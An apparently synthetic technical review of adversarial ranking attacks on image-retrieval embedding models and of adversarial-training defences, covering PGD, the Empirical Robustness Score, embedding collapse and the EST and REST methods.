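# Adversarial training for deep metric learning and its effect on white-box and transferred ranking attacks

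## How embedding models rank images and how small perturbations change the ranking

Deep metric learning trains neural networks to measure how similar two images are. Such a network, called an embedding model, maps each image to a vector of a few hundred numbers, so that less similar images have vectors that are farther apart. Product search by photograph, face recognition and person re-identification (finding the same person in pictures from different cameras) all use embedding models. The system maps a query image to a vector, then ranks the images in a stored collection, called the gallery, by how close their vectors are to the query's.

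An attacker who changes the pixels of one image by amounts too small to see can push the correct matches far down the ranking or bring a chosen image to the top. Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026), in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, attacked two recent systems, SuperVLAD and BoQ, which work out where a camera stood by retrieving geo-tagged pictures of the same place. Both build on DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network. On unaltered photographs, the systems placed a correct picture first for 84% and 88% of queries, averaged over four benchmarks. Under an attack that changed no colour value by more than 1/255 of its range, the figure fell to zero for SuperVLAD and to at most 0.2% for BoQ.

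The main defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. It makes embedding models harder to attack but less accurate on ordinary images, and the form that works for image classifiers tends to fail here. Both problems come from how embedding models learn to rank.

### Ranking by distance

Most embedding models scale their output vectors to length one, which places every image on the surface of a sphere. The sphere has 512 dimensions in the experiments of Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking*, the source of much of the terminology in this field. The Euclidean distance d between two such vectors runs from 0, when they coincide, to 2, when they point in opposite directions. If θ is the angle between them, then

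d² = 2 − 2 cos θ.

A smaller distance therefore always means a larger cosine similarity, so ranking by either gives the same order. Papers report both, and the formula converts one into the other. For example, a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to a distance of 1, and a cosine of 0 (vectors at right angles) to a distance of about 1.41.

Retrieval accuracy is often reported as R@1 and mean average precision (mAP). R@1 is the share of queries whose nearest gallery image is a correct match. mAP depends on the whole ranking. At each correct match in a query's ranking, the share of results so far that are correct is recorded. The mean of those shares is the query's average precision, and mAP is the mean over all queries. R@1 is easier to score well on because it requires only one correct match, at the top. An undefended model that Zhou and colleagues trained on photographs of birds reached an R@1 of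 53.9% but an mAP of 26.1%. Definitions of mAP also vary. *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning* (Roth, Milbich and colleagues, 2020) used one version that stops after as many results as the class has images and another that stops after 1,000, so mAP figures from different papers may not be comparable.

Most research on defences uses three datasets, whose sizes and standard splits Roth and colleagues give:

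- CUB (CUB-200-2011) has 11,788 photographs of birds in 200 classes, with the first 100 classes for training and the last 100 for testing.
- CARS (CARS196) has 16,185 photographs of cars in 196 classes, with 98 for training and 98 for testing.
- SOP (Stanford Online Products) has 120,053 product photographs in 22,634 classes, with 11,318 for training and 11,316 for testing. Most of its classes contain only a few images.

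CUB and CARS therefore test a model on classes it was not trained on. SOP does too, since its training and test class counts add up to its total number of classes. This is harder than recognising new pictures of familiar classes and closer to real use, where shops add products and cameras record new people. Some experiments also use MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which consist of small greyscale images of handwritten digits and clothing, respectively.

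### Learning from triplets

The classic way to train an embedding model uses triplets of images. A triplet has an anchor a, a positive p from the same class and a negative n from another class. The triplet loss is

max(0, d(a,p) − d(a,n) + margin).

The loss is zero once the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive is by at least the margin. Until then, each training step pulls the positive towards the anchor and pushes the negative away from it. In *FaceNet*, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) trained Google's face recognition system with this loss on unit-length vectors, using squared distances and a margin of 0.2. Research on defences mostly keeps the margin of 0.2 but uses unsquared distances.

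The part of the loss that depends on the images has a name of its own. Zhou and Patel (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning*, call it the hardness of the triplet:

H = d(a,p) − d(a,n).

Since each distance lies between 0 and 2, hardness lies between −2 and 2. When hardness is above zero, the triplet is in the wrong order. Between −0.2 and zero, the order is right but the negative is still inside the margin, so the loss is positive. Below −0.2, the loss is zero and the network learns nothing from the triplet.

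The number of possible triplets grows with the cube of the number of images, and most soon become too easy to improve the model, so the choice of triplets matters. Random sampling takes any positive and any negative from the current batch of training images. Hardest sampling takes the negative nearest to the anchor. Semi-hard sampling, which Schroff and colleagues introduced, takes a negative that is farther from the anchor than the positive is but still inside the margin. They avoided the hardest examples because mislabelled and badly photographed faces would dominate a search for them across the whole training set, and because the hardest negatives could collapse the model early in training, giving every image the same vector.

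Zhou and Patel also use soft-hard sampling, which picks a hard positive along with a hard negative. They compared the hardness of triplets chosen by each strategy, using CUB images and a ResNet-18 (a small convolutional network) that had been trained to classify images but not yet trained on triplets. Mean hardness was −0.164 for random triplets, −0.126 for semi-hard, −0.085 for soft-hard and 0.044 for hardest. These means span only about 0.2 on a scale from −2 to 2, and an attack can change a triplet's hardness by much more than that.

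### The perturbation budget and projected gradient descent

An attack needs a limit on how much it can change an image, since anyone can change a search result by replacing the image altogether. The usual limit is a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. On the common scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 lets a value of 120 become anything from 112 to 128. The attacker may change every pixel, raising some values and lowering others.

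Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to spend the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack for image classifiers. The attacker first writes the goal as a number to increase, then computes the gradient of that number with respect to each pixel, which shows whether the pixel should become lighter or darker. One step changes every pixel by a fixed amount α in the direction that helps:

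x(t+1) = clip( x(t) + α · sign(gradient) ).

If a pixel has changed by more than the budget allows, clipping reduces the change to the budget. To decrease a quantity, the attacker subtracts the step instead of adding it. For a budget of 8/255, Zhou and colleagues took 32 steps of 1/255 each.

### What an attacker may want from a ranking

A classifier labels each image separately, so an attack on it has one obvious aim, a wrong label. In a ranking, each image's place depends on the query and on every other image in the gallery, and attackers can have different aims. *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (Zhou, Niu and colleagues, 2020) sorts these aims by which image the attacker can alter and whether the attacker wants to raise or lower the result. A seller who uploads product photographs controls candidates, the images in the gallery, and may want to raise one of their own (candidate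 attack plus, or CA+). A seller who can tamper with a competitor's photograph may want to lower it (CA−). Someone who intercepts queries on their way to the search engine can alter the query to raise (QA+) or lower (QA−) chosen products.

A rank is a whole number and has no useful gradient, so PGD cannot optimize it directly, and the attack uses distances instead. For CA+, the attacker minimizes the sum of max(0, d(q,c) − d(q,x)) over the chosen queries q and all other gallery images x, where c is the altered candidate. Each term reaches zero when c is no farther from q than x is, so x no longer ranks above c for that query. The other three attacks reverse the sign or swap the roles of query and candidate.

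A small shift in the query's vector can change the ranking, as an example with made-up distances shows. Suppose the gallery holds three images. A is a true match at distance 0.60 from the query, B belongs to another class and lies at 0.70, and C is a second true match at 0.90. The order is A, B, C, so the first result is correct and the average precision is (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. The triplet of query, A and B has a hardness of −0.10. The attacker then alters the query so that its vector moves by 0.10, away from A and towards B. The new distances are 0.66 to A, 0.64 to B and 0.93 to C. B now ranks first, the hardness rises to 0.02, and the average precision drops to (1/2 + 2/3)/2 = 0.58.

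Moving a vector changes its distance to any other point by at most the length of the move. A query attack can increase the distance to A and decrease the distance to B with the same move, so closing the gap of 0.10 takes a shift of at least 0.05. An attacker who can alter only image B changes only the query's distance to B, and therefore needs a shift of at least 0.10.

Undefended models allow far larger shifts than this. One attack looks for the perturbation that moves an image's vector as far as possible from its clean position, regardless of the ranking. On Zhou and colleagues' undefended CUB model, with a budget of 8/255, the shift averaged 1.76 out of a possible 2. The targeted mismatch attack (TMA) instead pulls the query towards an unrelated target image by raising the cosine similarity between their vectors. On the same model, it reached an average cosine similarity of 0.883, or a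 distance of about 0.48. An attacked query would then return much the same results as the target image.

Shifts of this size give an attacker nearly complete control over ranks. In their 2020 experiments on SOP, Zhou and colleagues used a budget of 0.01, about 2.5/255, and measured rank as a percentage of the way down the list. For a single query, the attack moved randomly chosen candidates up from an average of 50% to 0.0%, and moved candidates near the top down from 1.9% to 99.7%. Raising one candidate for ten unrelated queries at once is harder, since one vector cannot be close to ten scattered points, but the average rank still reached 2.6%. On MNIST, the same budget moved candidates only from 50% to 44.6%. In their 2021 paper, Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the difficulty of the dataset and partly to image size, since a larger image gives the attacker more pixels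 to change.

If a query attack moves the query's vector far, the whole result list changes. A search for a lamp may then return shelves and toasters, which a user would notice. Zhou and colleagues therefore added an optional term that keeps the query's original top results in place while the chosen candidates move. This term makes the attack harder to notice but also weaker.

The attacker's aim is simpler when a system uses only its first result. Kira and colleagues count an attack as successful when that result is wrong. Their version of PGD takes the query's distance to its nearest correct picture, subtracts its distance to the nearest wrong one, and increases the difference. They leave out the max(0, ...) of the triplet loss because it makes the loss flat at zero for queries that the model answers with confidence. PGD would then have no direction to follow, and the model would look robust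 only because the attack had never started.

### White-box and transferred attacks

All of these attacks need gradients, which are computed from the network's weights. A white-box attack uses the gradients of the model it targets. Defenders can use white-box attacks to evaluate the worst case, and attackers can use them in practice when a company deploys a publicly released model.

An attacker often has no access to the target model's weights, but can compute a perturbation on another model, the surrogate, and apply it unchanged to the target. This is called a transferred attack. It can work because networks with similar training tend to share weaknesses, though it may be much weaker on the target. In a small test on MNIST by Zhou and colleagues in 2020, a CA+ attack raised candidates from 50% to 2.1% of the way down the ranking on the network used to compute it, but only to 31.3% on a ResNet-18.

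An attacker can also train a surrogate to copy the target retrieval system. *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) trained such a copy using only the ranked lists the target returned, assuming that its architecture was known, and then attacked the copy. The paper also showed that an attacker can add one fixed perturbation to any query instead of computing a new one for each image. This cut mAP by at least half on standard benchmarks of buildings and landmarks, and it also disturbed the results of Google Images.

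Since an attacker with the weights can do anything that one without them can, white-box results should limit how much damage a transferred attack can cause. Zhou and Patel rely on this argument when they test their defence only against white-box attacks. It holds as long as the white-box attack finds a perturbation close to the worst possible one. Some defences merely make the gradients useless, which is called gradient masking. PGD then fails on the defended model, but a perturbation computed on an ordinary surrogate model may still succeed. Zhou and Patel argue that adversarial training does not mask gradients, which is a reason for confidence, but transferred attacks still need to be measured.

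### The Empirical Robustness Score

Attacks can have many different aims, so a defence can look strong against one and weak against another. In 2021 Zhou and colleagues proposed the Empirical Robustness Score (ERS) to summarise a model's resistance in one number. It combines nine white-box attacks, one of which counts twice because it yields both a distance and a recall figure. Each of the ten results is converted to a scale from 0 to 100, where higher means more robust, and ERS is their unweighted average. The table shows the calculation for the undefended CUB model at a budget of 8/255, where z is the raw result.

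| Entry | Attacker's aim | Raw result z | Rule | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA+ | Raise a candidate by altering it | Rank 0.0% | 2z | 0.0 |
| CA− | Lower a candidate by altering it | Rank 100.0% | 100 − z | 0.0 |
| QA+ | Raise a candidate by altering the query | Rank 0.0% | 2z | 0.0 |
| QA− | Lower a candidate by altering the query | Rank 99.9% | 100 − z | 0.1 |
| TMA | Pull the query towards an unrelated target | Cosine 0.883 | 100(1 − z) | 11.7 |
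| ES:D | Shift the query's vector as far as possible | Distance 1.762 | 100(1 − z/2) | 11.9 |
| ES:R | Same attack, effect on recall | R@1 0.0% | z | 0.0 |
| LTM | Bring other classes closer than true matches | R@1 0.0% | z | 0.0 |
| GTM | Pull the query towards the nearest image of another class | R@1 14.1% | z | 14.1 |
| GTT | Push the first result out of the top four | Stays in 0.0% of cases | z | 0.0 |

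The scores add up to 37.8, which gives an ERS of 3.8. The CA+ and QA+ values are doubled so that a randomly chosen candidate that stays at 50% despite the attack earns the full 100. Undefended models score similarly on the other two datasets, with 3.6 on CARS and 4.0 on SOP. ERS leaves out transferred attacks on the assumption that a model that resists the easier white-box attacks will also resist the harder transferred ones. It also combines ranks, distances and recall, which are different kinds of quantity, so two models with equal scores may have different weaknesses.

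### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues gave adversarial training its standard form. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the worst permitted version of each image:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where x is an image, y its label and δ any perturbation within the budget. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. In practice each training step first runs PGD against the current network and then updates the weights on the resulting images. The cost is considerable. With eight PGD steps, every update needs nine passes forward and backward through the network in place of one.

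Adversarial training worked for classifiers. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image and reached nearly the same loss each time, which suggests that PGD comes close to solving the inner problem of maximizing the loss. Their best network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest attack they tried in 2017.

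The translation to triplets looks straightforward. The attacker now perturbs three images at once and maximises the triplet loss:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over r₁, r₂, r₃ of max(0, d(a + r₁, p + r₂) − d(a + r₁, n + r₃) + margin) ],

where d(·,·) now stands for the distance between the vectors of two images, and r₁, r₂ and r₃ are perturbations within the budget. The margin is constant, so maximising this loss amounts to pushing hardness as far as it will go towards its upper limit of 2. The network would then have to learn from triplets far harder than any that sampling supplies, and Zhou and Patel, like earlier researchers, found that this direct form of training easily ends in collapse.

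## Why ordinary adversarial training collapses an embedding

When an attacker maximises the triplet loss at every training step and the network minimises it, the distances between vectors shrink, and positives and negatives mix until neither is reliably closer to the anchor. *Collapse-Aware Triplet Decoupling for Adversarially Robust Image Retrieval* (Tian, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports both effects on the CUB dataset. In ordinary training, the average distance between images in a batch held steady while the gap between positives and negatives widened. In direct adversarial training, the average distance fell sharply and the gap fluctuated around zero, with large dips below it.

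### Why collapse lowers the loss

Suppose a network has collapsed and gives every image the same vector. All distances are then zero, so hardness is zero and the loss of every triplet equals the margin, 0.2. A perturbation of any size leaves this loss unchanged, because the attacked images get the same vector too.

A network that keeps images apart can bring its loss on clean images down to zero. Under attack, if H′ is the hardness of the attacked triplet, the loss is max(0, H′ + 0.2). This is never less than H′ + 0.2, so

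average attacked loss ≥ average H′ + 0.2.

If the attacker can push average hardness above zero, the working network has a higher loss than the collapsed one. At the maximum hardness of 2, its loss would be 2.2, eleven times that of the collapsed network.

The attacker does not need to move the vectors far. If each of the three vectors moves by s, the anchor-positive distance can grow by up to 2s and the anchor-negative distance can shrink by up to 2s, so hardness can rise by up to 4s. A triplet with a clean hardness of −0.4, well outside the margin, could reach zero with shifts of only 0.1, far below the average shift of 1.76 on the undefended CUB model. Even smaller shifts could be enough before the network has learned from triplets, because random CUB triplets start at a mean hardness of −0.164, which shifts of 0.041 could cancel. These are best cases for the attacker, since Tian and colleagues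 show that the full 4s requires the anchor to lie on a line between the positive and the negative, and other arrangements give less.

When the attacked hardness H′ is positive, partial shrinkage also lowers the loss, so gradient descent can reach collapse in small steps. If the vectors crowd together so that all distances, including those the attacker creates, are scaled by a factor c below 1, the attacked hardness becomes cH′ and the loss of a triplet inside the margin becomes cH′ + 0.2. With H′ at 0.4, the loss falls from 0.6 at full size to 0.4 at half size and 0.2 at collapse. When H′ is negative, spreading the embedding out lowers the loss and shrinking it raises the loss. With H′ at −0.1, for example, the loss rises from 0.1 at full size to 0.15 at half size and 0.2 at collapse.

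A network robust enough to keep hardness below zero under attack would therefore have a lower loss than a collapsed one. Early in training, though, the network is far from that robust, and shrinking the embedding lowers the loss immediately.

The gradients also do little to reverse a collapse. In the formulas that Zhou and colleagues give, the triplet loss pulls the positive and pushes the negative with equal strength. If the two have nearly the same vector, the pull and the push are in opposite directions, and the two parts of the anchor's gradient cancel. All three images pass through the same weights, so if the network also responds to them in nearly the same way, the weight updates cancel too, and nothing separates the images again.

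### Classifiers can fail in the same way

A classifier can also produce the same output for every input. If it gives each of K classes the same probability, its cross-entropy loss (the usual loss for classifiers) is log K, which is 2.30 for ten classes and 4.61 for 100. An attack must push the average loss above log K before this constant output becomes the better solution. For an embedding, this threshold is the margin, regardless of the number of classes.

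The two losses have different scales, so it is more useful to compare how badly the attacked model must perform before a constant output does better than to compare 2.30 with 0.2. A constant classifier does as well as a random guess among K classes, and a collapsed embedding does as well as a coin toss between one positive and one negative. An attacker can reduce a model to a coin toss more easily than to a guess among 100 classes, and when attacking an embedding, it can alter three images instead of one.

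Classifiers do degenerate when the budget is large enough. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* that for linear classifiers there is a budget beyond which setting all weights to zero is optimal, which makes the output constant. They plot an example with a single input x = 1, a single weight θ and the loss log(1 + exp(θx)). Without an attack, a large negative weight brings the loss close to zero. With a budget of 0.6, the attacker can lower x only to 0.4, so a large negative weight still works. With a budget of 1.2, the attacker can lower x to −0.2. A weight of zero then gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, and every other weight gives a higher loss.

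The proof does not extend to deep networks, but Liu and colleagues found similar behaviour in them. With large budgets, networks trained on CIFAR-10 had small gradients during the first 2,000 updates and stayed close to their starting weights. Some runs ended in a constant classifier. This usually happened to narrow networks, when every unit in one layer output zero for every training image. Later layers then received no information about the image, and earlier layers received no gradient.

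One remedy is to start with a perturbation budget of zero and raise it gradually. On MNIST, with a final budget of 0.4 of the pixel range, this cut the error under PGD from 8.6% to 6.6% and the error on clean images from 1.6% to 1.1%. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) similarly trains the first epochs at half the budget.

### Collapse without an attack

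Schroff and colleagues reported collapse without any attack when they trained on the hardest negatives, which were ordinary photographs that the network happened to place close to the anchor. An attack on the triplet loss deliberately produces the same kind of triplet.

Xuan, Stylianou and colleagues (2020), in *Hard negative examples are hard, but useful*, traced this collapse to two effects. The first comes from scaling vectors to length one. A loss based on cosine similarity pushes the negative's vector in the direction opposite to the anchor's. If the two vectors are close, this push points almost straight into the unit sphere, and rescaling undoes most of it. When the vectors are 10° apart, only 17% of the push acts along the surface.

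Squared distances have the same weakness, since on the unit sphere they are equivalent to cosine similarity. When the vectors are close, the gradient of the unsquared distance keeps its full strength and points nearly along the surface. This fits with *In Defense of the Triplet Loss for Person Re-Identification* (Hermans, Beyer and Leibe, 2017), which reports that squared distances made training more prone to collapse, although it does not compare the two side by side or scale its vectors to unit length. Since most research on defences uses unsquared distances, this first effect probably contributes little to collapse under attack.

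The second effect, which Xuan and colleagues call entanglement, does not depend on the choice of distance. A change to the weights tends to move similar images in similar ways. If the negative is very close to the anchor, an update that pulls the anchor towards the positive drags the negative along. Xuan and colleagues modelled this by adding a share of the change in one similarity to the change in the other:

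total change in S(a,n) = own change in S(a,n) + p · S(a,p) · S(a,n) · change in S(a,p),

where S is cosine similarity and p sets the strength of the effect. The share grows as the three images come closer together. In their simulation, triplets with a very similar negative drifted until both similarities reached 1 and all three vectors coincided.

In actual training, hard triplets also moved towards this point within the first 12 iterations. Training on the hardest negatives got stuck there on CUB, CARS and Hotels-50K (a hotel recognition dataset), where a large share of triplets were hard from the start.

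Xuan and colleagues then changed the loss to drop the pull on the positive and only push the negative away whenever the negative was more similar to the anchor than the positive was. Without that pull, training on the hardest negatives no longer collapsed, which supports their explanation. R@1 on Hotels-50K reached 29.2%, compared with 18.8% for semi-hard sampling.

Whether training on hard negatives collapses an embedding can vary erratically with the margin. Hermans and colleagues searched large parts of MARS, a dataset of pedestrian video tracks, for hard triplets. With a margin of 0.2, the network reached an mAP of 61.4%, but with margins of 0.1 and 0.5 it got stuck at 16.6% and 32.0%. When they instead took the hardest positive and negative within each small batch, mAP was about 65% at all three margins.

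Xu, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *Mathematical Justification of Hard Negative Mining via Isometric Approximation Theorem*, suggest that collapse becomes likely when a batch holds many more images than the vectors have dimensions. They prove that, with a margin of zero, training on the hardest triplets is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to moving the vectors towards the nearest arrangement that puts every triplet in the right order. With many points in few dimensions, that arrangement is often a tight cluster. The link to batch size is a hypothesis, but it fits the two best-known cases. The model trained by Schroff and colleagues, with well over a thousand images per batch and 128 dimensions, collapsed, while the main model trained by Hermans and colleagues, with 72 images per batch and the same number of dimensions, did not.

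Batch size does not explain collapse under attack, however. Zhou and Patel used 112 images per batch and 512 dimensions, settings that should avoid collapse. Their model trained successfully on the hardest negatives without attacks, reaching an R@1 of 48.9%, but the same setup collapsed repeatedly when attacks were added.

### Collapse under attack

Zhou and Patel tested how much added hardness the training can tolerate. Their attack, called hardness manipulation, raises the hardness of one triplet (the source) until it matches that of a second, clean triplet (the target) with the same anchor. They drew sources and targets with each of five sampling strategies: the random, semi-hard, soft-hard and hardest strategies described earlier, and distance-weighted sampling, which chooses negatives with a probability that depends on their distance from the anchor. The table gives R@1 on CUB after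 the last epoch, in per cent, for a ResNet-18 trained with a budget of 8/255. There was no attack where source and target use the same strategy.

| Source | Random target | Semi-hard target | Soft-hard target | Distance-weighted target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.9 (no attack) | 27.0 | Collapse | Collapse | Collapse |
| Semi-hard | 43.9 | 44.0 (no attack) | Collapse | Collapse | Collapse |
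| Soft-hard | 48.3 | 38.4 | 55.7 (no attack) | Collapse | Collapse |
| Distance-weighted | 52.7 | 50.7 | Collapse | 51.4 (no attack) | 54.7 |
| Hardest | 51.0 | 52.2 | Collapse | 52.6 | 48.9 (no attack) |

The strategies appear in order of mean hardness, so the target is harder on average than the source in the ten pairings above the diagonal. Eight of these pairings collapsed. Distance-weighted sources with hardest targets did not collapse because the two means differ by only 0.001 (0.043 and 0.044), which made the attack very weak. Random sources with semi-hard targets also did not collapse, although the attack was substantial.

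No model with semi-hard targets collapsed, which fits the tipping point derived above, since semi-hard triplets always have a hardness below zero. In the soft-hard column, a mean below zero did not prevent collapse. Soft-hard triplets had a mean hardness of −0.085 before training, yet every attacked model with soft-hard targets collapsed. Their hardness varies more than that of the other strategies, and Zhou and Patel attribute the two collapses below the diagonal, both slow, to this variation. A minority of very hard triplets can apparently start a collapse, as one would expect if entanglement acts on each triplet separately.

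A run with a fixed target of zero tests the tipping point more directly. If the attack reaches this target, a working embedding has a loss of at least 0.2, which is no better than a collapsed one. Zhou and Patel's model ended with an R@1 of 0.8%, about chance level for 100 test classes. Attacks could not move its vectors (average shift 0.000), and the cosine similarity between an attacked query and an unrelated target image was 1.000. The model still received an ERS of 29.7 because several attacks have no effect on a constant vector. With a fixed target of −0.1, a working embedding can reach a loss of 0.1, half that of a collapsed one, and R@1 was 36.8%.

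Tian and colleagues show that attacking fewer images at a time does not prevent collapse. They trained models without collapse control, perturbing only the anchor, only the positive and negative, or alternating between these two options from batch to batch. R@1 was 7.8%, 4.4% and 0.8%, respectively. When they added the collapse control from their method, CA-TRIDE, the corresponding models reached 33.8% to 34.9% on CUB.

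### Telling total collapse from partial collapse

In a total collapse, all images receive nearly the same vector and retrieval is no better than chance. The ranking may still work if the collapse is only partial, even though distances shrink markedly. For example, in the models that Tian and colleagues trained with collapse control, the average distance on CUB was 0.287 between images of different classes and 0.226 between images of the same class. A distance of 0.287 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.96, so even different species had nearly parallel vectors, yet R@1 was 34.9%. On SOP, the distances were 0.664 and 0.438, and R@1 was 48.3%.

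The simplest check for collapse is to compare the mean pairwise distance between embeddings of a sample of clean images with that of a model trained on the same data without attacks. A value near zero means total collapse, and a large drop means at least partial collapse. The mean distance does not measure whether the order of the images is preserved.

For that, Tian and colleagues use separability, the gap between the average anchor-negative and anchor-positive distances divided by the mean distance:

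separability = ( d(a,n) − d(a,p) ) / mean distance.

Suppose the average distance is 1.2 to negatives and 0.8 to positives, with a mean of 1.0. Separability is 0.4. If the whole embedding shrinks to a quarter of its size, the distances become 0.3 and 0.2, and separability is still 0.4. If the distances are instead 1.01 and 0.99, the embedding is as spread out as it was originally, but separability drops to 0.02 because positives and negatives have mixed. Separability is negative when negatives are closer on average than positives.

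A third check counts how many of each image's ten nearest neighbours in the original model are still among its ten nearest in the defended model. It needs no labels and suits models fine-tuned from a good pretrained network. In a gallery of 5,000 images, chance gives an overlap of about 0.2%, and a totally collapsed model should score close to that. Uniform shrinkage does not affect the overlap because it leaves neighbours unchanged. A moderate drop is harder to interpret, since training for a new task also changes which images count as similar.

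Some signs of collapse are easy to misread. A training loss that settles at 0.2 is consistent with collapse, but any set of triplets with a hardness of zero has the same loss, however far apart the vectors are. Hermans and colleagues warn that scaling vectors to length one can hide a slow collapse, so it helps to also track their lengths before scaling. Small embedding shifts under attack can also mislead, because collapse shrinks them along with all other distances. A shift of 0.2 changes the ranking far more when images are 0.25 apart on average than when they are 1.2 apart. Tian and colleagues therefore divide shifts by the mean distance before comparing attacks.

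## Training against the largest embedding shift

In 2020, Zhou and colleagues found that direct adversarial training failed even when the attack altered only the anchor. The training loss also diverged when they mixed clean triplets with triplets attacked in a single gradient step. They also noted that this kind of training would have to deal with each ranking attack separately, so they looked for something that all the attacks have in common.

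Every ranking attack must shift an embedding far enough to change the ranking, although raising a candidate and lowering it usually require opposite directions. A query attack can swap two gallery images only if it shifts the query's embedding by at least half the difference between their distances to the query. Limiting the shift would therefore protect the order of any two images whose distances differ by more than twice the limit, whatever the attacker's goal.

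Adversarial training reduces the shifts that PGD finds, but it cannot guarantee such a limit because a larger shift may exist. *RetrievalGuard* (Wu, Zhang and Huang, 2022) offers a provable guarantee. It smooths a retrieval model and bounds the smoothed model's Lipschitz constant, so the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change to the image. This gives a radius within which no perturbation can alter R@1. The radius limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, not the largest change to a single pixel.

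### The Embedding-Shifted Triplet

The defence that Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2020 later became known as the Embedding-Shifted Triplet (EST). Each training step has four parts:

1. Sample a triplet of clean images: anchor a, positive p and negative n.
2. For each image x separately, use PGD to find the perturbation r(x) within the budget that maximises d(x + r, x), the distance from the image's clean position.
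3. Replace all three images with their attacked versions and compute the ordinary triplet loss.
4. Update the weights, then attack the next triplet using the updated network.

The loss is therefore

L(EST) = max(0, d(a + r(a), p + r(p)) − d(a + r(a), n + r(n)) + margin).

The network has to rank images correctly after the attack has moved their embeddings, which should be easier if the embeddings move less. This loss has no term that measures the shift.

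On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3 of the pixel range, an attacker could raise a candidate from halfway down an undefended model's ranking to 2.1% of the way down, but only to 30.7% with EST. R@1 fell from 99.1% to 98.3%. The first-layer weights of the defended network were closer to zero, so small changes to many pixels added up to a smaller change in the layer's output.

EST did much worse on harder datasets. When Zhou and colleagues tested it on CUB in 2021, R@1 fell from 53.9% to 8.5%, while ERS rose only from 3.8 to 5.3. Using a larger network, ResNet-50, helped somewhat, giving an R@1 of 18.7% and an ERS of 12.4. Replacing PGD with a single gradient step reduced the computation needed for training and brought R@1 on CUB back to 47.7%, but ERS was 3.5, no better than without a defence.

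### Partial rather than total collapse

The EST attack moves each image without regard to the other two in its triplet, so it makes some triplets harder and others easier. This weakens the incentive to collapse. Suppose half of the attacked triplets have a hardness of 0.4 and the other half −0.6. With a margin of 0.2, the losses are 0.6 and 0, or 0.30 on average. If the whole embedding shrinks to a third of its size, the average loss falls to 0.17. If it shrinks to a point, the average loss is 0.20, so in this made-up example a partial collapse gives the lowest loss.

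Zhou and colleagues report that EST converges without collapse, but their measurements suggest it can shrink the embedding considerably. On Fashion-MNIST, the targeted mismatch attack (TMA) brought queries to an average cosine similarity of 0.955 with unrelated target images, a distance of about 0.30. The largest shift PGD found averaged 0.381. If TMA moved queries no farther than this shift, the clean query and its target were at most about 0.68 apart on average, compared with 1.41 for vectors at right angles.

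The results above use random triplet sampling. With distance-weighted sampling on CUB, EST came close to total collapse, with an R@1 of 6.3% and an average shift of 0.013, and the targeted attack reached a cosine of 1.000. By the same calculation, unrelated images were less than 0.05 apart. The model's ERS was still 20.6, almost four times that of the EST model trained with random sampling.

### Misleading gradients and lost triplets

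In 2021, Zhou and colleagues gave two reasons why EST learns slowly and poorly. Both follow from the gradients of the triplet loss. Let u(x,y) be the vector of length one that points from y's position to x's. When the loss is positive, the gradients are

- for the anchor: u(a,p) − u(a,n)
- for the positive: u(p,a)
- for the negative: u(a,n).

Training moves each vector against its gradient, so the positive moves straight towards the anchor and the negative straight away from it. Under EST, however, these directions depend on where the attack has moved the images' embeddings.

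The table shows two made-up triplets on a flat plane. The attack moves every vector by 0.6, and the margin is 0.2.

| Triplet | Anchor | Positive | Negative | Hardness | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, clean | (0, 0) | (0, 0.2) | (1, 0) | −0.80 | 0 |
| Easy, attacked | (0.6, 0) | (0, 0.8) | (0.4, 0) | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Hard, clean | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.4) | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Hard, attacked | (0, −0.6) | (−0.1, 0) | (0, 1) | −0.99 | 0 |

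In the easy triplet, the attacked anchor ends up to the right of the attacked negative. Training therefore pushes the negative to the left, towards the clean anchor and positive. If the same weight update also moves the clean negative to the left, it comes closer to the anchor, although it was already far enough away. Zhou and colleagues call this a misleading gradient. Because the attack has no set direction, the gradient can mislead in a different direction at the next training step.

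In the hard triplet, by contrast, the network ranks the clean images in the wrong order and should learn from them, but the attack happens to move the positive closer to the anchor than the negative. The loss drops to zero, so the triplet contributes nothing to the update.

Zhou and Patel likewise say that EST learns inefficiently from a weak adversary that raises the loss only indirectly. In 2021, Zhou and colleagues proposed replacing EST with the anti-collapse triplet, which gives the attack a direction by pulling the positive and negative together.

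### Leaving the anchor clean

To test the argument about misleading gradients, Zhou and colleagues trained models with a revised version, REST, that attacks the positive and negative but leaves the anchor (the query) clean. In the easy triplet above, the anchor would stay at (0, 0), and training would correctly push the attacked negative at (0.4, 0) to the right, away from the anchor. Gradients can still mislead if the attack moves the negative past the anchor, for example to (−0.2, 0). Training would then push it farther left, and a clean negative that moved the same way would approach the anchor.

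The table gives results for an undefended model, EST, and REST, in that order. Training and testing both used a perturbation budget of 77/255 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 on the other datasets.

| Dataset | R@1 (%) | ERS | Average largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.0 → 98.3 → 98.8 | 13.3 → 40.5 → 71.9 | 1.314 → 0.572 → 0.291 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.6 → 78.6 → 79.8 | 4.5 → 36.4 → 56.9 | 1.531 → 0.381 → 0.360 |
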